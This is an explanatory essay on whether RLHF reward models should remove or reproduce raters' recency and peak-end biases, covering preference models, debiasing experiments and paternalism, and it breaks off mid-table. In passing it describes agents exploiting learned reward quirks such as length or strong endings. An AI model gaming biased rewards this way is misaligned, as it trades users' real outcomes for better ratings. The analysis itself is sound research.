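# Whether reward models should correct or reproduce raters' recency and salience biases

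## How ratings become rewards, and where the biases enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts step by step, such as a robot controller or a chatbot writing an answer) receives a number, the reward, after each step and adjusts what it does to collect more of it. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, but people can still judge the result, as most people can tell a clean table from a dirty one. The people who judge the agent's behaviour are called raters. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements so that it can score any behaviour, and the agent trains to raise that score.

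Psychologists found in the early 1990s that people looking back on an experience give far more weight to its most intense moment and its ending than to other moments. If raters judge an agent's behaviour in the same way, their ratings will have the same bias, and training on those ratings will push the agent towards strong finishes and striking moments, whatever happens in between. A designer can try to remove the bias, keep it, or account for it when interpreting the ratings and then train the agent without it. The choice matters most for long-horizon agents, which take many steps over hours or days before anyone judges their work.

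### From comparisons to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled an older idea up to Atari games and simulated robots, and later work largely follows its method. The agent produces trajectories, each the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. Software picks pairs of short clips from these, which researchers usually call "segments", and shows them to a rater. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds. A contractor who had read a sentence or two about the task watched both clips and chose the better one, declared a tie or passed, which took three to five seconds on average. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, the agent trains against the latest scores, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. Each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of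 a person's time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Raters in this scheme never state a reward. They only choose, so the designer has to supply a rule that links the hidden rewards to the choices, and that rule is the preference model. The standard one works on the partial return of a clip, which is the plain sum of the rewards within it. Write R₁ and R₂ for the partial returns of two clips. The probability that a rater prefers the first is then

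P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The probability that the rater prefers a clip is a logistic function of the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. If the sums are equal, the rater picks either clip half the time. A lead of 1 gives the clip with the higher sum a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. They also allow a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

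Fitting the reward model means adjusting its rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The comparisons do not determine what each step is worth, because many different assignments of reward to steps produce the same ordering of clips. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* about their 350 human comparisons of an off-road robot's routes, and they add a penalty that keeps the learned rewards small and smooth. How credit for a whole clip spreads over its steps therefore depends largely on the preference model.

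Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all recent work assumed partial return, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still lists it as the most common choice. The usual reward model for language models is similar. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the same logistic function of a difference in scores, but with one score for each complete response instead of a sum over steps. Human feedback is now only one part of how developers train language models after their initial training on text. Another part rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation, and raters' biases don't directly affect those rewards.

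### The assumption that every step counts equally

The partial return is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the rewards within a clip. A mistake in the first second lowers it exactly as much as the same mistake in the last. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that leaving out a discount on time could amount to treating the rater as indifferent to when things happen, and that inferring the rater's own discount would also be reasonable.

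The assumption is a strong claim about psychology. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, spell out that it requires the rater to assess each step on its own and then add up the assessments accurately, without weights. They keep it for its simplicity and mathematical convenience, but acknowledge that it has no well-evidenced psychological basis. It is convenient because an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs a separate reward for each step. But they also point out that a video, unlike a line plot of the same run, takes time to watch, and that a person who has just watched one may give more weight to its later parts, which are fresher in memory, and to its most intense ones.

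Recency bias is giving the later part of what the rater saw more weight than its value warrants, and salience bias is doing the same with striking or intense moments. If a robot carries a glass across a room and drops it in the final second, a rater who marks the clip down heavily is showing neither bias, because the final second really was that bad. Knox and colleagues suspect that raters also care how promising a situation the clip ends in, which would be a good reason to give the ending more weight.

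The psychological findings behind the two biases concern people's memories of their own experiences. According to the peak–end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. They remember some of the rest, according to *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025), but do not use it when they evaluate the experience. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) documented this in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* with viewers of pleasant and unpleasant film clips, a setting similar to a rater's.

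An example in Kahneman and colleagues (1993), *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, shows both at once. People read series of discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes of an episode. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less aversive than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort to the end. The extra rating raises the total from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 6. Economists and psychologists distinguish experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience is moment by moment, added up over its length, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the person afterwards judges it to have been. The two rank these episodes differently. The standard preference model treats a rater's choice as a report of experienced utility.

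Recency bias is easy to write down. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of simulated raters with various human failings, and one of these raters scores a clip of H steps by the sum, from t = 1 to H, of

γ^(H−t) · r_t

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The last step has weight 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on back to the start. One can picture a rater who keeps a running tally and, before adding each new reward, lets the old tally fade by a fixed fraction. With γ = 1 nothing fades and the plain sum returns. Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for this rater and describe the behaviour as "myopic", which invites confusion, because the usual discount in reinforcement learning runs the other way. Nayak and colleagues, for example, put a factor of γ^t on the rewards in their model of the rater, also with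 γ = 0.9, and that favours the *early* steps of a clip.

Salience has no such simple formula. A fixed list of weights, one for each position in the clip, can't reproduce the peak–end rule, because which step is the peak depends on all the others.

### Two plans

Suppose an agent can follow either of two 50-step plans. Plan A earns a reward of 1 on every step. Plan B earns nothing for the first 40 steps and then 2 on each of the last 10. A rater watches both in full and picks one.

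| How the rater scores a plan | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum (partial return) | 50 | 20 |
| Recency weighting, γ = 0.9 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Average of peak and end | 1 | 2 |
| Discount on later steps, γ = 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

A scores far higher on the plain sum, and the standard preference model gives a rater almost no chance of choosing B. If the scores are recency-weighted, the same logistic rule predicts that the rater chooses B about 96% of the time. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps carry roughly two thirds of the clip's total weight, and the first step carries about 0.5% as much weight as the last.

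The simulated rater would prefer B at any γ below about 0.936, not only at 0.9, and would prefer A above that. At γ = 0.9, A's score never passes 10 however many steps of steady work are added, so a version of A that ran for a thousand steps and earned 1,000 would still lose to B's 13. A strong enough recency bias therefore produces a kind of duration neglect without any separate assumption about length. The value 0.9 is only a setting for the simulated rater, and whether real raters of AI systems discount anything like this steeply is an empirical question.

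### The question in a footnote

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that raters assess each step independently. Its reward model keeps a hidden state, a running summary of the trajectory so far, and the reward for a step can depend on that summary. This makes the reward history-dependent, or "non-Markovian". The summary may represent a fact about the world that the agent's record leaves out, such as whether the agent has already picked up a key, or something in the rater's head, such as a mood or a lingering impression of an earlier moment. Early and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same in both cases and call the choice between the two readings a matter of taste. The choice matters much more when deciding how to use the model than when fitting it, since an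 agent should presumably take account of the key, but it is far from obvious that it should cater to a rater's lingering impression.

One of their examples is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. In a footnote to it, they ask whether an agent whose reward model has captured a cognitive bias should maximise reward with the bias included or removed. With the bias included, the agent might save its effort for the peak and the end of the holiday, whereas without it the agent would give every moment equal weight. They connect this question to the gap between experienced and remembered utility, and to the distinction between first- and second-order preferences (what people want, and what they want to want). They leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise, but say that "it is essential to include the biases in the reward model" whichever answer is right.

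If a reward model makes no allowance for recency, it can attribute a rater's extra weight on late steps to the activities in them. In the two-plan example, the rater chooses B 96% of the time. Suppose we fit the standard preference model to that choice, with a step of A's steady work worth 1 and an idle step worth 0. The sums can match the label only if each of B's last ten steps is worth about 5.3, though the rater values each at 2. The model doesn't account for when a step occurs, so it assigns the extra value to whatever the agent was doing late in the clip. An agent trained on these rewards will pursue that activity at any time, including at the start, where the rater would have given it almost no weight. With thousands of comparisons, the fit would not settle on exactly 5.3, but it would still be pulled in that direction wherever some activities tend to come last. When a language model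 gets one score per response, there is no credit to divide among steps, and the full bias can enter that score.

The claim in the footnote depends on the bias being present in the labels. If a better way of collecting ratings kept it out, there would be no bias for the standard preference model to leave out.

So the footnote contains two questions, and a designer can answer yes to one and no to the other. The first is whether the bias belongs in the preference model, the account of how raters answer. That is a factual question, which we can test by checking whether a model with the extra weight predicts new choices better than a model without it. The second is whether the bias belongs in what the agent trains to maximise, and predictive accuracy can't settle that. Even if the preference model is exactly right about our rater, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 and 2, an agent trained on the weighted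 score follows plan B, while one trained on the plain sum of the same rewards follows plan A. Early and colleagues answer yes to the first question and leave the second open.

Removing the bias means collecting or treating ratings so that the reward model does not carry the extra weight. Reproducing it means training the agent to maximise the score raters would give, extra weight included. Modelling it means including the extra weight in the preference model, where it helps to explain the labels, but training the agent only on the underlying rewards. Reproduction leads to plan B, and the other two, if they work, lead to plan A. Removal depends on the designers of the rating task getting unbiased judgements from raters. Modelling depends on telling a reward of 2 with a recency bias from a reward of 5.3 without one, and the rater's choice between A and B fits both equally well.

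## The case for removing the bias

The case for removing recency and salience biases from reward models starts from the claim that raters' answers only partly reveal what they prefer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that people hold "true preferences", which a cognitive bias can obscure in the choices they express (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). On this view, the reward model should learn what the rater would have chosen without the bias, even if the rater chose something else.

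The hidden preference may be the better guide because the rater might side with it after thinking longer. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) observe that biases sometimes lead people to decisions they would not endorse on deeper reflection, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI. They aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood every reason behind an AI system's output and could reflect without limit. By that standard, a rater who picks plan B over plan A in the earlier example has made a mistake if they would switch to A after seeing both plans' rewards laid out step by step.

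Horter and colleagues also argue that language models don't need to inherit people's mental shortcuts. These shortcuts let people decide quickly, with some loss of accuracy, but a language model doesn't work under the same limits of time and effort. The argument extends to recency. A rater may rely on the ending because nobody can hold a forty-minute run in mind, but a reward model can process the whole log.

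### Errors that more ratings can't fix

If raters made only random mistakes, a designer could correct for them by collecting more ratings. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two plans 60% of the time. A majority of 101 such raters picks the better plan about 98% of the time. Recency bias doesn't cancel out this way. The recency-weighted rater in the earlier example picks plan B about 96% of the time, and a majority of five such raters picks it more than 99.9% of the time, so extra ratings make the wrong answer look more certain.

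Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and they list cognitive biases among the things that lower label quality. They class the problem as tractable, but the usual allowance for error doesn't solve it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which accounts for lapses of attention that could favor either answer, but not for a bias that most raters share.

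Training can also make a bias stronger than it was in the labels, so that a bias that tips most comparisons determines nearly all of the agent's behaviour. In one of Horter and colleagues' experiments, three out of four labels favoured a biased answer to a question and one favoured the sound answer. An agent trained on these labels in the standard way gave the sound answer about 1.8% of the time. The same training gave 47.9% sound answers when the labels divided evenly, and 1.8% again with five biased labels to one sound label. A logistic preference model fitted to a three-to-one split scores the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, and an agent that maximises reward chooses the higher-scoring answer rather than reproducing the split.

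Shah and colleagues describe a similar process with answer length. Reward models tend to favour longer responses. Raters may be rewarding informativeness, which correlates with length, or they may simply like long answers, and a tired rater who can't assess the content may fall back on "longer is better". The agent then exploits whatever link between length and approval the reward model has learned. The worry about recency is that an agent could exploit a strong finish in the same way.

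In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases known from people. They found each bias in at least some of the models, and more capable models were not clearly less biased. They think human biases probably enter through training, including training on human feedback. But the models had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so the results can't show how much of the bias came from raters.

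Shah and colleagues list biases that could influence raters, including "primacy and recency effects," egocentric bias, self-enhancement, acquiescence, risk aversion and myopia. They expect new biases to matter as AI improves and rating gets harder. They don't estimate how strong any of these biases is among raters. Primacy, which is extra weight on what came first, is the opposite of recency, so correcting for recency in raters who actually showed primacy would make the ratings worse.

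Two remedies have been proposed for bias in general. Designers can try to collect ratings in ways that avoid situations where bias is extreme. Alternatively, they can correct for bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, which means working back from biased answers to the preferences behind them. Inversion is a way of modelling the bias, since it keeps the biased labels and explains them.

### Changing how raters watch and answer

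The simplest way to weaken a memory effect is to make raters rely less on memory. A static display such as a line plot would do that by showing the whole run at once. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue used video for the experiments with people despite their concern about it. They placed the two short clips side by side, so that neither came first, let them loop indefinitely and set no time limit. They hoped that letting raters review any part as often as they liked would "partially mitigate" the peak–end effect, but they did not test whether it did.

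Looping should work better against recency than against salience. In a loop, the ending runs into the beginning, so the last thing a rater sees before answering could be any part of the clip, but a crash stays just as striking however often it repeats. Line plots are also open to salience bias, since a tall spike draws the eye, and many kinds of behaviour have no obvious plot. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm spreads any bias left in the labels over the whole trajectory, because it credits every step with an equal share of the trajectory's estimated value. In the two-plan example, plan B's forty idle steps would share in the credit for its strong finish.

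Shorter clips should help too. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a three-step clip still has 81% of the weight of the last, far more than in the 50-step plans. But the rater no longer sees how early work affects later results, which is what needs judging in many long tasks. A designer can also delay the rating until the consequences are visible.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the raters' answers more directly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised 2026), they try to influence how raters turn their values into a choice, without changing the values themselves. For example, if the designer's preference model assumes that raters add up rewards, the designer can get them to do so.

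Their raters judged short routes of a delivery van on a grid. Each move subtracted a point or two, a coin added one, reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Because the researchers taught raters these values beforehand, they could compute what any preference model predicted. Apart from a control group, they pushed raters towards either partial return or *regret*, which measures how far the van's moves fell short of the best available. In most of the experiments, chance played no part in the van's moves, so regret depended on the points already earned and on how good a position the van ended up in.

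| What the researchers changed | Raters per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed each route's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained raters to compute it and choose by it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Gave the same training, then asked about a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
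| Reworded the question only | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

The display in the first row is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true rewards, and a designer who had those would not need raters. The other changes are practical. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the partial return rule, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the regret rule. Designers cannot yet steer answers reliably this way. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted answers towards the rule it was meant to encourage, and one significantly shifted them towards the other rule.

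The groups were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 raters in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. Closer conformity usually led to better learned rewards, but raters trained in partial return were a clear exception. They followed the rule well when they judged the game they had trained on, yet the rewards learned from their answers did poorly. The researchers attributed this to partial return leaving too many reward functions that explain the answers equally well.

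These experiments did not test recency or salience. Nearly all the routes were three moves long, too short for even a γ of 0.9 to make much difference. But the experiments do show that the interface partly shapes how raters combine rewards, so an instruction to count every part of a run equally would plausibly have some effect.

Part of the training in partial return told raters not to choose a path because the van looked likely to score more in the future. When raters were later asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale from 1 to 7, those taught partial return averaged 4.2 and those taught regret averaged 6.3. So the raters trained to ignore where the van was heading did so with some reluctance. If raters give weight to the ending partly because of what they think will happen next, training them not to removes that judgement along with the bias.

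Changes to presentation have also had disappointing results in other research. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people checked answers from an AI model they knew was usually but not always right. The simple oversight procedures tested gave no overall advantage, although in the first study, showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Confirmation bias differs from recency bias, but these findings are a reason to measure whether a new display helps before relying on it.

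### Discounting suspect labels

Another family of methods leaves the rating task as it is and decides afterwards how far to trust each label. Horter and colleagues' version starts from a slightly fuller form of the standard preference model:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

The new term β (beta), known as the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the rater picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a high β the rater almost always picks the higher-reward option. Setting β = 1 gives the earlier formula. Designers normally use one value of β for every label, but Horter and colleagues give each label its own.

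An AI judge first looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. In their main experiment the judge was a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which compared the two answers in both orders so that their position would not sway the result. A second logistic formula turns the estimate into a value of β:

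β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a label loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. With the values they used, θ = 0.40 and k = 30, the formula is close to an on–off switch. A label with D = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.95, one with D = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05. The reward model then trains on all the labels, each with its own β, and the agent trains against the reward model as usual. A label with β near zero has almost no influence, because the preference model treats the choice as close to a coin flip whatever the rewards are.

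To remove the bias, the judge's weights must be able to outweigh a biased majority of labels. Suppose three labels favour the biased answer to a question and one favours the sound answer. Minimising the fitting loss gives the sound answer the higher reward only if its label's β is more than three times the β of each biased label. With five biased labels to one, the ratio must exceed five. No single fixed β can meet this condition, because changing its value changes only the size of the biased answer's lead.

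Horter and colleagues took their roughly 29,000 questions from Malberg and colleagues' tests, leaving out those on stereotyping. They reduced each multiple-choice question to its least biased and most biased options and counted the least biased as correct. They used no human raters, but simulated biased ones by marking the biased option as preferred in a set share of the labels, three out of four by default. Accuracy is the share of 2,900 held-out questions that the trained agent answered correctly.

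| Biased labels per sound label | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model scored 42.4% without this training, so training on labels that were three-quarters biased made it less biased. In the three-to-one case, fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as a weight of 1, as did random weights. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the judge's weights. On a separate set of 205 questions, with only 21 held out for testing, the method reached 49.2%, against roughly 9–10% for the fixed weights. Its lead over the untrained model on that set was not statistically significant. Truthfulness on an unrelated benchmark barely changed.

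The gains depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the agent's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed weights. For the four that it recognised with less than 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing, the rise was at most one point. This is expected given the threshold of three, because if the judge can't tell the answers apart, all four labels get similar weights and the biased majority wins. Horter and colleagues note that even an ineffective judge did no further harm, but accuracy had very little room to fall below 1.8%.

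They also tested how well the method tolerates a bad judge by adding noise to the judge's estimates until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. By their measure, the weights still helped more on average where the judge was right than they hurt where it was wrong. However, no agent was retrained on the recalculated weights, and a small average benefit may still fall short of the threefold difference that a three-to-one majority requires. The results for the four poorly detected biases are better evidence of what a weak judge can do.

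Another of their experiments, relevant to the advice to avoid situations of extreme bias, weighted labels by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of the rater's answer. Accuracy on the smaller set of questions was 9.4%, about the same as with fixed weights. Giving a suspect question less weight reduces the influence of its sound and biased labels alike, so the majority still decides. It also wastes the answers of raters who avoided the bias. Similarly, distrusting every trajectory with a dramatic ending would not correct for recency, because the judge has to know whether the ending got more weight than it deserved.

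### From quiz questions to long trajectories

Neither set of questions included recency in judging a sequence or the peak–end rule. The smaller set covered eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Malberg and colleagues chose their 30 biases from a chart of 188 by counting how often management publications mention each, so the absence of the peak–end rule reflects their interest in managers' decisions, not its importance for raters.

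Two of their tests come close to measuring recency bias in verdicts. The test for the availability heuristic (judging an event by how easily examples come to mind) asks for the probability of an outcome, with or without a recent example of it in the question. This involves recency, but the model is making a forecast, not judging something it has watched. The test for conservatism presents three pieces of evidence for option A, a conclusion in A's favour, and then three pieces of evidence for B. It counts a consistent preference for whichever option came first as bias. A judge with a recency bias would favour the later option, so the test would not count it as conservative.

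A more basic difference is that the quiz questions have a right answer that doesn't depend on the rater. Horter and colleagues introduce their subject with the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An AI judge can spot this error without knowing anything about the person who made it.

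A judge can identify a few errors about sequences without knowing how bad each event was. When people judged an episode with discomfort ratings of 2, 5, 8, 4 less aversive than one with ratings of 2, 5, 8, they preferred an episode that contained all of the other's discomfort and more. Similarly, if two runs are identical except that in one the agent goes on to do further minor damage, a judge could flag a rater who prefers the longer run, at least if total harm is what counts. Most pairs of trajectories are not nested like this. To decide whether a rater overweighted a dropped glass at the end of a clip, the judge needs to know how bad dropping the glass was, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn from raters.

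The method also needs some labels that the bias didn't affect. In the simulation, a quarter of the labels were sound and the judge had to find them, but recency bias probably affects every rating of a long run to some degree. It changes the outcome only in pairs where one run did better early and the other did better late. A perfect judge would discard the labels in which the run that did better late won for the wrong reason, and keep the pairs in which recency made no difference. But close comparisons between early and late work often show how raters weigh one against the other, and each label discarded on a long task may have taken someone an hour.

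Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's estimates were systematically backwards, and reversed them there. They tuned θ and k on questions whose sound answers they already knew. Doing the same for recency would require trajectories for which someone had already established how much the ending should count. An AI judge might also share the raters' bias, since Malberg and colleagues found many human biases in language models.

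### The worry about paternalism

In the simulation, the labels taken together pointed to the wrong answer on every question, so anything the agent learned about which answer was sound came from the judge. The method succeeded by letting an AI overrule most of the raters. Horter and colleagues ask what it means to recover a person's true preference when the person chose something else, and they say that letting a language model decide the truth despite explicit feedback risks paternalism.

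They answer that they reinterpret people's choices only where many psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people who use a language model may accept its advice with little questioning, so shortcuts that serve a rater well enough should not pass into the model unexamined. They also cite evidence that people sometimes want machines to act on the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording.

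The first part of the argument works well for the Linda problem, where probability theory shows the error. It is weaker for endings and striking moments. Experiments show that people give these extra weight, but calling this irrational assumes that an experience or a piece of work is worth the sum of its moments. A rater could reject that assumption, and the argument then depends on who has authority over the judgement.

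The second part concerns people other than the rater, so it doesn't depend on persuading the rater. A rater who prefers plan B to plan A loses nothing, but whoever relies on the agent gets 20 units of reward instead of 50. That is a good reason to remove the bias when raters are contractors judging work that someone else will use. The reason is weaker when the rater and the user are the same person, as when a customer gives their own holiday a star rating.

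## The case for reproducing the bias

The case for leaving the bias in is strongest when a customer gives their own holiday a star rating. The result affects nobody else, and once the holiday is over, the customer is left mostly with the memory. If that memory depends mainly on the best day and the last one, a planner that spends the budget on those two days is arguably giving the customer what they want. More generally, designers may have no right to overrule the people whose judgements they asked for. They can also check a predicted rating against real ratings, whereas nobody can observe the underlying reward that a correction tries to recover.

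### What people remember and act on

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a hypothetical patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have very different experienced utility for him but the same *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. An economist who inferred his welfare from his choices would conclude that the shocks don't matter to him.

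People with ordinary memories have a milder form of this problem. They can learn from an experience only what they remember of it, so their later choices follow remembered utility. Kahneman and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and went on for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the long one, because they remembered it as less bad. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer, and none described the last part of the long one as pleasant.

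Kahneman and colleagues treat this as a mistake, but it also suggests a reason to care about remembered utility. People rely on their memory of past moments to decide whether to go back to a doctor, finish a course or use an assistant again.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could put this to use. Patients who remember a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, as awful may not come back for the next one, which could let a cancer go unnoticed. The trial included 682 outpatients at a Canadian hospital. Each patient's group assignment stayed in a sealed envelope until the final stage of the examination, so staff couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. For 337 patients, staff were told to let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the last minutes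 milder. The other 345 had the usual procedure. Patients didn't know which group they were in. They reported their pain every minute during the examination and rated the whole of it after the sedatives had worn off.

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Average pain throughout (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Average pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
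| Total discomfort as remembered (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients given the extended procedure clearly remembered it more favourably (P = 0.006 for the rating and 0.002 for the ranking), but the effect on their behaviour is less certain. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, return visits did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference became significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings. With those adjustments, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). Most of the benefit went to patients who had few of the usual reasons to return. Among them, 43% of the extended group came back, compared with 32% of the usual group.

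Redelmeier and colleagues give two reasons for improving a patient's memory of a procedure: the memory affects later decisions, and a bad memory is unpleasant in itself. Both reasons could apply to an AI system that provides experiences. Early and colleagues' holiday planner, for example, could arrange the schedule and the budget to favour the moments that customers will remember.

Suppose the planner can give a customer a holiday with seven days worth 2 each, or one with five days worth 1 each and two worth 3 each, ending on one of the better days. The even holiday has an experienced utility of 14, and the uneven one has 11. By the peak–end rule, the customer remembers the even holiday as a 2 and the uneven one as a 3. A planner that reproduces the bias chooses the uneven holiday, and the customer is more likely to book again.

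### What the better memory costs

The customer has given up three units of enjoyment for that memory. In the colonoscopy trial, the tradeoff was extra time with a tube in the body, which did nothing to reduce the pain patients had already felt. Leaving the tube in longer adds discomfort for any given patient, but the group measurements don't show this because the extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average and the patients who had them happened to report slightly less pain throughout. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the usual one.

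Kahneman and colleagues offer a formal reason to side with the sum of the moments. They start from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a moment feels when the person reports it at the time, and propose three axioms for the total value of an experience:

- Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, doesn't change the total.
- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

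They prove that the axioms hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by the sum over time of each moment's value. The value can be any rescaling of instant utility that keeps neutral moments at zero and never gives a better moment a lower value. The order of the moments then makes no difference.

The first two axioms are enough to show that the extended procedure was worse. Adding three neutral minutes to the end of the usual procedure leaves the total unchanged, and making those minutes mildly painful can't raise it. Recency weighting violates the first axiom. With γ = 0.9, plan A's score of 9.9 falls to about 3.5 if ten idle steps follow it. By this standard, a holiday would lose most of its value if the customer then spent a few uneventful days at home.

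Someone who rejects the sum will probably object to the third axiom, which implies that the value of an afternoon doesn't depend on the morning. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this is false of activities. Whether a long walk or a book is better after lunch depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They answer that the tennis affects how the walk feels, which instant utility already includes. This accounts for tiredness and contrast, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks a holiday should build to a climax even if no single moment feels better for it. Such a person values the shape of the experience itself, which the axioms assume has no value.

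The sum can also include the value of memories, alongside that of the experience itself. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a safari in Kenya that extends to the slide shows and storytelling afterward. Time spent remembering a holiday has its own instant utility, so the uneven holiday is better if the customer gets more than three extra units of pleasure from remembering it. That is possible for a honeymoon and unlikely for a weekend. A designer can handle return visits to the hospital the same way, by adding the value of catching a cancer early.

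Raters of AI systems are also rarely in the patient's position. When a contractor judges work that someone else will use, improving the contractor's memory of it has no value. Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgement has made experienced utility the relevant standard. Remembered utility should be similarly limited to cases where the agent's product is an experience and the rater is the person who had it.

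### Whether designers may overrule raters

For most raters, then, the case for keeping the bias can't rest on their memories, but it could rest on their right to decide. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what they are asking raters to contribute, and distinguishes three possible roles. A rater can be an *extension* of the designers, giving the answers they would have given if they had time. A rater can provide *evidence*, helping the designers find out something they don't know. Or a rater can have *authority*, so that their answer binds the designers because of who the rater is, whether or not it is correct.

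Coyne doesn't discuss recency or salience bias, but the three roles have different implications for correcting them.

| Role of the rater | Why the designer listens | May the designer correct for recency? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | The rater stands in for the designer | Yes, whenever the designer disagrees |
| Evidence about a fact | The rater may have noticed or known something | Yes, with good grounds to think the rater erred |
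| Evidence about a community's views | The rater is a sample of the community | Only if the designer wants considered views and not first impressions |
| Authority | The rater represents people with a right to decide | Not without the raters' agreement |

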